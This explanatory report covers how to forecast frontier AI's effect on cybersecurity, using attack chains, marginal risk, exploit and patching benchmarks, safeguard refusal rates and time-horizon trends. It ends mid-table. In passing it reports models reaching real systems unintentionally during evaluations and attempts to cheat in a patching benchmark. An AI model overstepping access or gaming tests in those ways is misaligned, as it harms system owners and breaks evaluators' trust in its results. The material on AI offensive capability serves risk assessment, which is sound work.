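# Forecasting the effect of frontier AI on cybersecurity: benchmarks, literature reviews and expert surveys

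## What a forecast of AI's effect on cybersecurity has to estimate

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems, and the data and services that depend on them, from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. A forecast of frontier AI's effect on cybersecurity estimates how the most capable general AI models, and the agents built on them, affect attackers and defenders now and over the next few years. Forecasters base their estimates on test scores, research papers, incident reports and expert judgement.

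### Flaws, attacks and defences

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. For example, a dental practice's online booking software might have a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on the practice's server by sending the booking page the right input. The flaw is the vulnerability, and the input is the exploit.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as the software company does not know about it, because the company has had zero days to fix it. Once the flaw comes to light, it is an N-day, where N is the number of days since. The company may have published a patch by then, but the practice stays exposed until somebody there installs it. Many serious intrusions depend on N-days. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports a finding by the National Cyber Security Centre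 (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws for which the victim had not installed an available patch in time.

An exploit is only one part of an attack. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) divide an attack on a computer system into seven steps, from choosing a target to reaching the attacker's goal. They adapted this attack chain from two schemes that security professionals commonly use.

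| Step | What the attacker does | At the dental practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Looks for targets and gathers information on them | Searches the internet for practices that run the booking software |
| 2. Weaponisation | Prepares the exploit and the malicious software | Writes an exploit for the flaw and pairs it with a program that locks files |
| 3. Delivery | Gets the package to the victim | Sends it through the public booking page |
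| 4. Exploitation | Triggers the flaw | Gains the power to run commands on the server |
| 5. Installation | Puts the malicious software in place | Leaves the program on the server |
| 6. Command and control | Opens a channel for giving orders from afar | Steers the server from another country and widens their access |
| 7. Action on objectives | Does what the attack was for | Copies the patient records, locks the originals and demands a ransom |

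The chain matters to a forecaster because the attacker needs all of it. Suppose each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole attack then works 0.9⁷ of the time, or about 48%. An AI system that makes weaponisation flawless lifts that only to 53%. But if weaponisation used to work one time in twenty, the same improvement takes the attack from under 3% to 53%. Real attackers retry steps and skip some, so this is only an illustration, but it is the reason a forecaster wants to know *which* step a model has become good at. (Potter and colleagues class attacks on people, such as fraud with a cloned voice, separately, by their goals and methods.)

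The same researchers divide defence into five steps. The first is proactive testing, in which the software company, or a tester it hires, looks for flaws in the booking page before a criminal finds them. The second is attack detection, such as a monitoring tool raising an alert when the practice's server sends out patient records at three in the morning. In the third, triage and forensics, investigators reproduce the flaw and trace its cause. The company's programmers then develop a fix. Finally, the practice deploys it, which may mean taking the booking page offline on a working day and checking whether the new version still works with the billing system.

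Different people carry out these steps, and AI does not speed them all up equally. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that AI can greatly shorten reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities, while checking alerts, coordinating a response and deploying patches depend on several teams and on care not to break anything. Writing a patch faster does little for an organization whose IT contractor visits only every two weeks.

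Some skills also belong to both lists. Software companies find vulnerabilities as part of proactive testing, and criminals find them as part of weaponisation. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, describes this double use. A high score for finding vulnerabilities is therefore not enough to tell which side will gain.

### Marginal risk

A forecast of AI's effect on cybersecurity has to estimate marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what attackers could already do without it. Potter and colleagues define this as new threats that frontier AI introduces or amplifies, through intentional misuse, beyond traditional attack methods. If criminals would have broken into 200 dental practices this year without AI and break into 260 with it, the marginal figure is 60, even if they used AI in all 260.

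Nobody observes the 200, so it has to be estimated from past trends, comparisons between groups with and without AI, or judgement. This is the least reliable part of many estimates. Uplift, the gain that access to AI gives a person or group in a particular task, is a related quantity that is easier to estimate. Researchers can measure it by giving the tool to some people and withholding it from others.

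So far, AI appears to have amplified existing threats more than it has created new ones. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used known weaknesses, and their activity was easy to detect, but AI let them work faster, search exhaustively and spend less. These gains still count as marginal risk, because an attacker who can try every practice in the country instead of ten poses a greater threat even without new techniques.

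The definition excludes accidents and the help AI gives to defenders, and a forecaster has to decide how to treat each. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Nobody intended this, so it is not misuse, though the owners of those systems may not care about the distinction. Marginal risk also covers only what AI adds on the attacking side, so an estimate of AI's total effect has to weigh the defenders' gains against it.

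### Capability, use, success and harm

People who say that AI will "increase cyber risk" can mean at least four things. They may be talking about capability (what a model can do in a test), use (what attackers and defenders actually do with AI), success (how many attacks get through) or harm (such as money lost, records exposed and hospital operations cancelled). People often quote a forecast of one as if it were a forecast of another, usually by treating a test result as a measure of harm.

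The dental software example shows that a large gain in attackers' speed can cause a much smaller increase in harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software company publishes a patch, and every twenty days half of the practices that still lack it install it. A gang can study the patch to work out which flaw it closes. Without AI, the gang needs twenty days to turn that into a working exploit, when half the practices are still exposed. With AI it needs one day, when about 97% are still exposed. Working twenty times faster therefore slightly less than doubles the number of practices open to attack. If the gang has only enough people to handle thirty ransom negotiations a month, and was already handling thirty, the harm it does may hardly change. If the company had used the same model to find and fix the flaw before selling the software, the gang would have had nothing to exploit.

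Harm can also grow by a larger factor than capability. If AI writes exploits for a gang that has nobody able to write one, the gang can go from no victims to some, an increase that can't be expressed as a ratio. A forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of how capability translates into harm, which accounts for patching habits, criminal manpower and defenders' own use of AI.

Events in the autumn of 2026 looked like the dental example. At the start of November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, pointed to technology companies fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and to more than a thousand patches in a month for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Capability had plainly risen, and so had its use by defenders. The missing rise in exploitation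 is weak reassurance, because victims can take months to discover a break-in, some never report it, and every published patch gives attackers another N-day to use against whoever has not installed it. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC announced three weeks later is a rise in use, and does not establish how many of those attacks would have happened anyway.

### Three kinds of evidence

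A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems under conditions they can control and repeat. The results are evidence of what a model can do, and they are the most exact evidence in the field. Potter and colleagues collected 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and sorted them by the step of attack or defence each one covers. A benchmark score does not show whether any criminal has the model, wants to use it for that task, or would get past an attentive defender.

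Literature reviewers gather research papers, company reports and accounts of real incidents to establish what people have demonstrated so far and where. They mainly help estimate use, since incident reports are nearly the only public record of what attackers do with AI. Their evidence on success and harm is uneven, because a report exists only if somebody noticed the attack and chose to publish. Potter and colleagues, who narrowed more than 500 papers to 183, found that most reports give the final damage but omit the steps that led to it. That makes it hard to say which steps AI helped with, or whether AI changed the outcome.

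In an expert survey, researchers ask people who know the field what they believe is happening and what they expect. The questions can concern any of the four levels, including harm, and can cover future years, for which there is nothing yet to test or report. This makes surveys useful but also hard to check. The answers are not independent of the other evidence, since the experts have read the same benchmark results and incident reports as everyone else. Samples can also be small. Of the 129 people who opened the survey by Potter and colleagues, 34 completed it.

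Harm is the hardest part of the forecast to estimate because benchmarks do not measure it, incident reports record only part of it, and experts mostly have to infer it. Even the tools for measuring capability are immature. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's capabilities in cyber operations or tracking how they change.

### Who needs the forecasts

Developers need forecasts when they decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions. Under OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, a model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The threshold is defined by capability but exists because of concern about harm, so OpenAI also needs to estimate how much harm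 a model's capabilities would lead to. That depends partly on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI reports that, in tests with prompts designed to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many people try, how often they can try again, and what they could do with the answers to requests the model doesn't refuse.

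Governments use forecasts to issue warnings and to decide how to spend money. The NCSC publishes its own, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which has projections to 2028. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that by then somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure. This forecast is about use, so a single attack would fulfil it, however small the damage. The British government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will search for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Of the five defence steps, this money supports proactive testing and attack detection. A step-by-step forecast should help the government judge whether the money would do more good if spent on getting patches installed.

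Defenders with budgets, such as a hospital, a bank or a dental practice, want to know how soon attacks will start after a patch appears, and whether attackers who used to ignore organisations of their size will keep doing so. They have little use for a global estimate. The answers to both questions have been changing quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that in December 2026 the NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

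### The position in December 2026

The best models can now break into a simulated company network with strong defences, without human help, in less than a day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models succeeded in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended. GPT-6 Astra still fails many harder tasks. In Irregular's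 outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a set of tasks on real software and hardware. The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable ability during 2027. Scores from 2024 and 2025 describe much weaker systems.

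## Choosing and reading cybersecurity benchmarks

A benchmark score is evidence about the step of attack or defence that the benchmark tests, but only weak evidence about the others. To use benchmarks in a forecast, a researcher lists the steps, matches each available benchmark to the step it tests, and marks the steps that have none. The scores are worth reading only after this, each alongside the conditions under which it was obtained. If a step has no benchmark, nobody has measured how well the models perform it, so they may be good or bad at it.

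### Which steps have benchmarks

Potter and colleagues started their 2025 map of 34 benchmarks with a few early, representative ones they knew from their own work, then added others cited in the papers that introduced those first few. Papers cite earlier work, so this method can miss the newest benchmarks. The table leaves out question-and-answer tests, and its counts add up to 40 because several benchmarks are counted in more than one row.

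| Side | Step | Activity | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Attack | 2 | Creating malicious software | 2 |
| Attack | 2 | Exploiting vulnerabilities | 7 |
| Attack | 3–5 | Initial access and delivery | 2 |
| Attack | 3–5 | Exploitation and installation | 3 |
| Attack | 3–5 | Persistence and evasion | 0 |
| Attack | 6–7 | Command and control, action on objectives | 1 |
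| Defence | 1 | Penetration testing (trial break-ins) | 1 |
| Defence | 1 | Detecting vulnerabilities | 12 |
| Defence | 2 | Detecting attacks | 4 |
| Defence | 3 | Reproducing flaws and tracing causes | 2 |
| Defence | 4 | Developing fixes | 5 |
| Defence | 5 | Deploying fixes | 0 |

Of the 40 entries, 19 concern finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. None tests persistence and evasion, which means staying on a machine after it restarts or its passwords change, and avoiding detection. None tests deploying fixes either. These gaps matter for the dental practice because much of the harm depends on whether an intruder can stay on the server unnoticed for a month and whether anybody installs the patch.

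Some of the filled rows are weaker than they look. Both benchmarks for the third defence step test whether a model can reproduce a flaw, not whether it can trace the cause. Many of the vulnerability-detection tests show the model a single function and label it safe or unsafe, although a function is often dangerous only because of code elsewhere in the program. The attack-detection data sets contain duplicates and accidental clues, which may help explain models' very high scores.

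Later work has mostly added tests of attack. The research organisation Epoch AI combined roughly fifteen cyber tests into one capability index, and its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies only one of them as explicitly about defence. The imbalance is slightly smaller than this count suggests, because defenders also need to find and reproduce flaws. But the index contains no test of deploying fixes, and a forecaster who relied on it would know almost nothing about how fast defenders are improving at the work that only they do.

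### From quizzes to simulated networks

Knowledge quizzes are the least realistic kind of test. On the 2,000-question version of CyberMetric, for example, GPT-3.5 answered 88.1% of questions correctly and the much stronger GPT-4o answered 91.25%, so the quiz barely distinguished them. A lack of knowledge was evidently not what held GPT-4o back on SecCodePLT, which includes a small network to attack, where Potter and colleagues put its rate for a complete attack at 0.2% by multiplying its success rates on five steps.

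In a capture-the-flag puzzle, an agent has to break into a program or server and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Cybench has 40 such puzzles from four professional-level competitions, and the score is the share solved. The format makes grading easy, but it also means the agent knows that there is a flag to find and roughly where. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a real attacker has no such clear objective. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use Cybench to measure uplift, which is how much a person gains from the agent's help, on the grounds that the puzzles match the separate skills an attack needs. But the agent solves the puzzles alone, so its score is weak evidence of uplift.

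Tests on known vulnerabilities use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The agent receives the code from before the patch and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. An answer counts if it crashes the old version but not the patched one. This rule is sensible, but a crash is still far from a working attack. In the dental example, a passing answer would show that a strange booking request can crash the server, whereas a criminal wants to run commands on it.

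ExploitBench, a 2026 benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes its scoring as a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to running any command the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). Software checks each capability automatically. This partial credit is useful to forecasters because it shows progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss. For example, all the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger the flaws, but only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reliably escaped the sandbox, the walled-off memory meant to contain such an attack.

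*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and marks each task pass or fail. It contains 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. To pass, the agent must retrieve a flag it can reach only by executing unauthorised code, and a second AI agent must judge that the exploit used the intended flaw.

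Patching benchmarks test defensive skill, and the scoring rule matters even more for them. Wang and colleagues count 40 tasks in BountyBench, which covers both exploiting and patching. A patch passes if the software still works and a human-written exploit no longer does. Potter and colleagues report that the best agents in 2025 passed more than 90% of the time on BountyBench but less than 30% of the time on SecCodePLT, which tests each patch against many generated inputs. Differences in the tasks may explain part of that gap, but a patch can also easily block the one exploit BountyBench uses and leave the flaw open to a slightly different one.

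A newer result fits this reading. Compagna (2026), of the software security company Endor Labs, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. Its code passed the functional tests in 59.8% of them but the security tests in only 19.0%. The runs also included record numbers of timeouts and attempts to cheat. Fable is the version of the model with Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so 19% may understate what the underlying model can do.

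Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only explicitly defensive test in Epoch's index. The model reads reports on how particular attackers operate and writes rules for spotting them in the activity logs of computers and cloud services. The model gets a mark between 0 and 1 for how well its rules work, and the benchmark score is the average of these marks.

Cyber ranges come closest to a real attack, because the agent has to find its own way through a simulated network of several machines. Their scoring rules differ too. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, two ranges built by AISI, the score is the average number of steps an agent completes. On CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, only complete runs count. An agent that always completed nine tenths of the steps in an attack would score 90% under the first rule and zero under the second. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own, and Liu and colleagues'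 PACEbench has 32 environments. Most ranges still leave out defenders, which Frontier Model Forum lists as a limitation. Without defenders, a range cannot test whether an agent can avoid detection, so the row for evasion remains largely empty.

### How quickly the scores went out of date

The scores that Potter and colleagues collected in 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. The table compares later results with their figures for Cybench and CyberGym and with Epoch AI's earliest zero score for CyScenarioBench. The later figures for Cybench and CyScenarioBench come from Epoch AI, and the one for CyberGym comes from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

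| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 22.5% (o3-mini) | Close to the maximum (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CyberGym | 17.9% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 83.1% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CyScenarioBench | 0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 36.7% (Claude Mythos 5) |

Even the later scores come from the first half of 2026. By September, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, which matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

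Cybench has reached saturation, the state in which the best systems score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer separates them. This misled people in the spring of 2026. Some observers noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had similar scores and concluded that the two were about equally capable. Epoch AI traces the confusion partly to tests on which both models were near the top. The harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, put Mythos Preview clearly ahead. (Another cause was that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.)

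Developers replace saturated tests, so the set of tests they report keeps changing. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed Cybench among the benchmarks that Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cited. In July Anthropic reported five cyber capability tests for Claude Opus 5, which did not include Cybench or CyberGym. Models have also saturated the ranges. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer Mythos version completed all of AISI's ranges, and OpenAI's models have since completed the harder Zero Energy range.

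Saturation can also leave an activity without a useful benchmark, even if the coverage table once showed many. Detecting vulnerabilities had twelve benchmarks in 2025, more than any other activity. In June 2026, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code. The nearest was a private Anthropic test that also involves exploitation. Finding vulnerabilities is one of the most important abilities for both attackers and defenders, but forecasters had to rely on counts of flaws found in real software, which depend on how much money people spend looking.

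### The same model with a different score

Two scores for the same model can differ widely because of choices the testers made. The simplest choice is how many attempts to allow. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@8 of 57% and a pass@16 of 81%.

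Converting an average pass@1 into a pass@k requires the results for each task. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on any attempt, while another always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but with sixteen attempts per task the first model's score rises to 81% while the second's stays at 10%. Epoch's index has to combine pass@1 results from CyberGym and ExploitGym with the pass@12 results OpenAI reports for its capture-the-flag tasks and the pass@16 results it reports for its ranges.

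Which figure is more relevant depends on the attack. A gang that can send malformed requests to the booking page all night unnoticed effectively has a large k. If a failed attempt crashes the server and brings in the IT contractor, k is close to one. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may get only one try with an exploit, so reliable ones are worth more.

Limits on time and tokens have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues normally stopped each ExploitGym task after two hours, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. They then gave two Claude models six hours. The older one, Claude Opus 4.6, made almost all its progress in the first half hour and stalled at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A short limit therefore lowers scores and also understates the gap between models, because only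 the stronger one can use the extra time. On ranges, the equivalent limit is usually the token budget. Epoch AI used AISI's results from runs with 100 million tokens, except for one model that had clearly stopped improving far earlier.

The scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work, can determine whether the model succeeds at all. On ExploitBench's standard scaffold, only Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution. One other scoreboard entry did so, for 2 of the 41 flaws, using a private scaffold. Wang and colleagues paired each model in ExploitGym with the coding scaffold recommended for it, and mention that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the prompts in the same experiment as identical. The extra file may have made little difference, but such discrepancies are a reason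 to read a benchmark's own paper as well as the developer's summary.

Instructions can also stop a model from giving up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, partly because Opus 4.7 often ended a run early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. ExploitBench has a "nudged" version in which the scaffold tells a model to continue if it stops too soon, as a patient criminal presumably would.

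Hints also raise scores. On AutoPenBench, a test of trial break-ins, GPT-4o succeeded 21% of the time alone and 64% with assistance. Most tests on known flaws include a hint because they give the agent a description of the flaw, and some give it much more. ExploitBench supplies the patch, which puts the agent in roughly the position of someone attacking an N-day. ExploitGym withholds the patch but provides an input that triggers the flaw. When OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a set of web applications to break into, it gives the model neither a description nor the source code, which is closer to hunting for a zero-day.

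Refusals, by contrast, can make a score understate what a model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on the complete attack in SecCodePLT, largely because it refused most of the requests. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues used special-access programmes in which the developers switch off their filters, but GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks. With OpenAI's normal filters on and the default prompt, GPT-5.5 went from 120 exploits to none. The first figure estimates what the model can do, and the second estimates what an ordinary customer gets from it without trying to evade the safeguards.

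Anthropic now sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has safeguards, and as Mythos, which approved users can use without them (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The safeguards can affect tests unrelated to security. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with harmless tasks. The same blogger describes how the safeguards on an earlier Fable passed the hardest tasks to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, in which case a score published for Fable partly measures Opus 4.8.

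Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that a model saw the answers during training. Solutions to old capture-the-flag puzzles and write-ups of famous vulnerabilities are all over the internet. One remedy is to use only problems that became public after training ended. Cheng and colleagues did this with SCONE-bench, in which models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts, programs that hold funds on a blockchain. They kept 12 real exploits from after January 1, 2026, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every one within eight attempts.

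That remedy leaves a sample of only 12 contracts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still get all 12 right about one time in twenty. Epoch AI describes SCONE-bench as a set of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100% on it, but that score appears to come from Cheng and colleagues' sentence about the 12 contracts.

The last condition is the state of the target. Modern systems have standard protections, such as placing data at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. ExploitGym's main results were measured with these protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

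| Model | Exploits, protections off | Still working, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

The protections stopped most of the exploits, including a larger share of those from the weaker models. Scores measured without the protections therefore overstate what all the models could do to a well-maintained system and understate the differences between them.

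Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, even when the tasks sound the same. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws (51%) and 157 of ExploitGym's 898 (17%). ExploitBench is harder in that it leaves the sandbox on, but easier in that it supplies the patch, uses only flaws known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, and combines the results of up to six attempts. ExploitGym allows one attempt and includes some flaws that cannot be exploited.

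### Correcting for an impossible 100%

Impossible tasks lower a benchmark's ceiling. ExploitGym's flaws come largely from automated bug-finding tools, and plenty of bugs crash a program without offering any way to take it over. In correspondence with Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimated that between 60% and 70% of the flaws allow code execution with protections off. Epoch AI took the midpoint and divided by the number of tasks that a perfect system could solve:

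0.65 × 898 = 583.7

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, which is 17.5% of all the tasks and 26.9% of the achievable ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120, which is 13.4% of all the tasks and 20.6% of the achievable ones. Mythos Preview's success rate on achievable tasks would be 25.0% or 29.1% at the two ends of the creators' range for how many tasks are achievable.

The correction leaves the ratio between the two models' scores unchanged, so it doesn't affect which is better or by how much. It does affect estimates of how much room for improvement is left. A future model with 500 successes would seem to have solved a little over half the benchmark, when it had solved about 86% of the solvable part. A forecaster using the raw figure would expect several more months or years of visible progress on a benchmark that was about to saturate.

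The 65% ceiling is an estimate, because nobody has written a working exploit for every task. The experiments establish a minimum of 27%, since agents solved 239 tasks when all the models and the six-hour runs are counted together. Epoch AI reports that its index hardly changes for any ceiling of 50% or more.

Epoch AI put the ceiling on CyberGym scores at 95% because about one description in twenty is too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects the true ceiling is lower, because the instructions do not make it very clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw and no other, and agents often crash the program in some other way. *CyberGym* reported such accidental finds in 2025, and Anthropic's recent models cause a crash of some kind in at least 95% of cases.

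In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, many of them through flaws other than the intended one. Mythos Preview leads by 8% if all flags count, and by 31% under the stricter rule, which counts only flags captured through the intended flaw. The stricter rule suits a software company that wants to know how dangerous a particular bug is. Counting all flags is arguably better for estimating what attackers could do, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

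### Checks for a reported score

The questions in the table apply to any reported score. The answers are for Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1% on CyberGym, which news reports often repeated in 2026.

| Question | Answer for this score |
|---|---|
| Which step does the task belong to? | Weaponisation for an attacker, triage for a defender |
| What counts as success? | A crash in the old version and none in the patched one |
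| What did the agent have to start with? | The source code and a description of the flaw |
| How many attempts did it get? | One |
| How many tasks are there? | 1,507, so luck moves the score by only a point or two (on Cybench, a single task is worth 2.5 points) |
| What is the highest possible score? | At most about 95%, which turns 83.1% into 87.5% |
| Could the answers have been in the training data? | Yes, since the flaws are historical, though Anthropic describes efforts to limit the effect |
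| Which version of the model was it, and were its safeguards on? | Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations |
| Was anything defending the target? | No |
| Who ran the test? | Anthropic, the model's developer |

Using the table, a reader can restate "Mythos Preview can hack 83% of real software" as "given the source code and a description of an old flaw, Mythos Preview can usually write an input that triggers it". That is still impressive, and a year earlier the best agents could do it about one time in five.

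## Projecting benchmark trends forward

To estimate what next year's models will do, forecasters need a measure that researchers have applied consistently to several generations of models and that can keep rising. Percentage scores are poorly suited to this because they stop at 100. The main alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering, and AISI has applied the method to cybersecurity.

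### How researchers calculate a time horizon

Researchers start with a set of tasks and find out how long each takes a human expert. AISI uses its "narrow cyber suite", a collection of self-contained tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

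The researchers then run a model on every task and fit a curve to its success rates, which usually fall as the tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is:

p(L) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂L))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes an expert L minutes, a reflects how good the model is overall, and b is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of L because going from 10 minutes to 20 increases difficulty much more than going from 500 to 510.

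The curve is easier to understand in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same number, e^b. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is:

H₈₀ = 2^((a − ln 4) / b)

Suppose a model has even odds of succeeding at 64-minute tasks, and its odds halve whenever the task length doubles (a = 4.159 and b = 0.693). Its odds are then 2 to 1 at 32 minutes and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, at 16 minutes. Its 50% time horizon is therefore 64 minutes and its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes, so a reported time horizon means little without the percentage.

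The 16 minutes in this example is AISI's actual estimate of the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the 64 minutes and the slope are invented. The horizon measures how long a task takes an expert, not how long the model works on it. The estimate means that the model should succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens on each.

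In the last step, the researchers fit an exponential to the horizons of the best models over time:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. Taking log₂ of both sides gives a straight line with a slope of 1/D. If the line rises by 0.213 doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/0.213, or 4.7 months. The fit includes only models that were the most capable available when they were released, so newer but weaker models do not lower the trend.

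### The estimates so far

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gave an eight-month doubling time the following month. By February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, emerged. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In late November its blog listed no newer headline estimate, although an analysis from the summer changes how to interpret the February one.

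AISI checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by refitting the trend with one model left out at a time. The estimates ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range is narrower than a full margin of error would be, because every refit used the same tasks and expert times. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI timed only a few experts on those.

If every expert time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too. The doubling time is still correct, but a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon is one doubling time too early. If only the times for the long tasks are wrong, the doubling time is also wrong.

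Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in June 2025 and found a doubling time of about 5 months. The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, though each model had only one attempt at a task.

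In the comments on his grant page, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Sean Peters says his work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus repeated the study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours.

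The projection depends heavily on the year the series starts. Over two years, three hours grows to about 16 hours at the slower Lyptus rate and about 56 at the faster one. Most forecasters would presumably prefer the recent rate because it describes the kind of model companies are now building, but it rests on fewer years of data. The agreement between groups is weaker support than it looks, because they tested many of the same models with much the same method and could share the same errors.

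### A worked projection

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it would go through 1.5 doublings in a year and reach about 45 minutes (16 × 2^1.5). Reaching 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, would require a 75-fold increase, which is 6.23 doublings and would take about 50 months.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon after 12 months | Time until a 20-hour horizon |
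|---|---|---|
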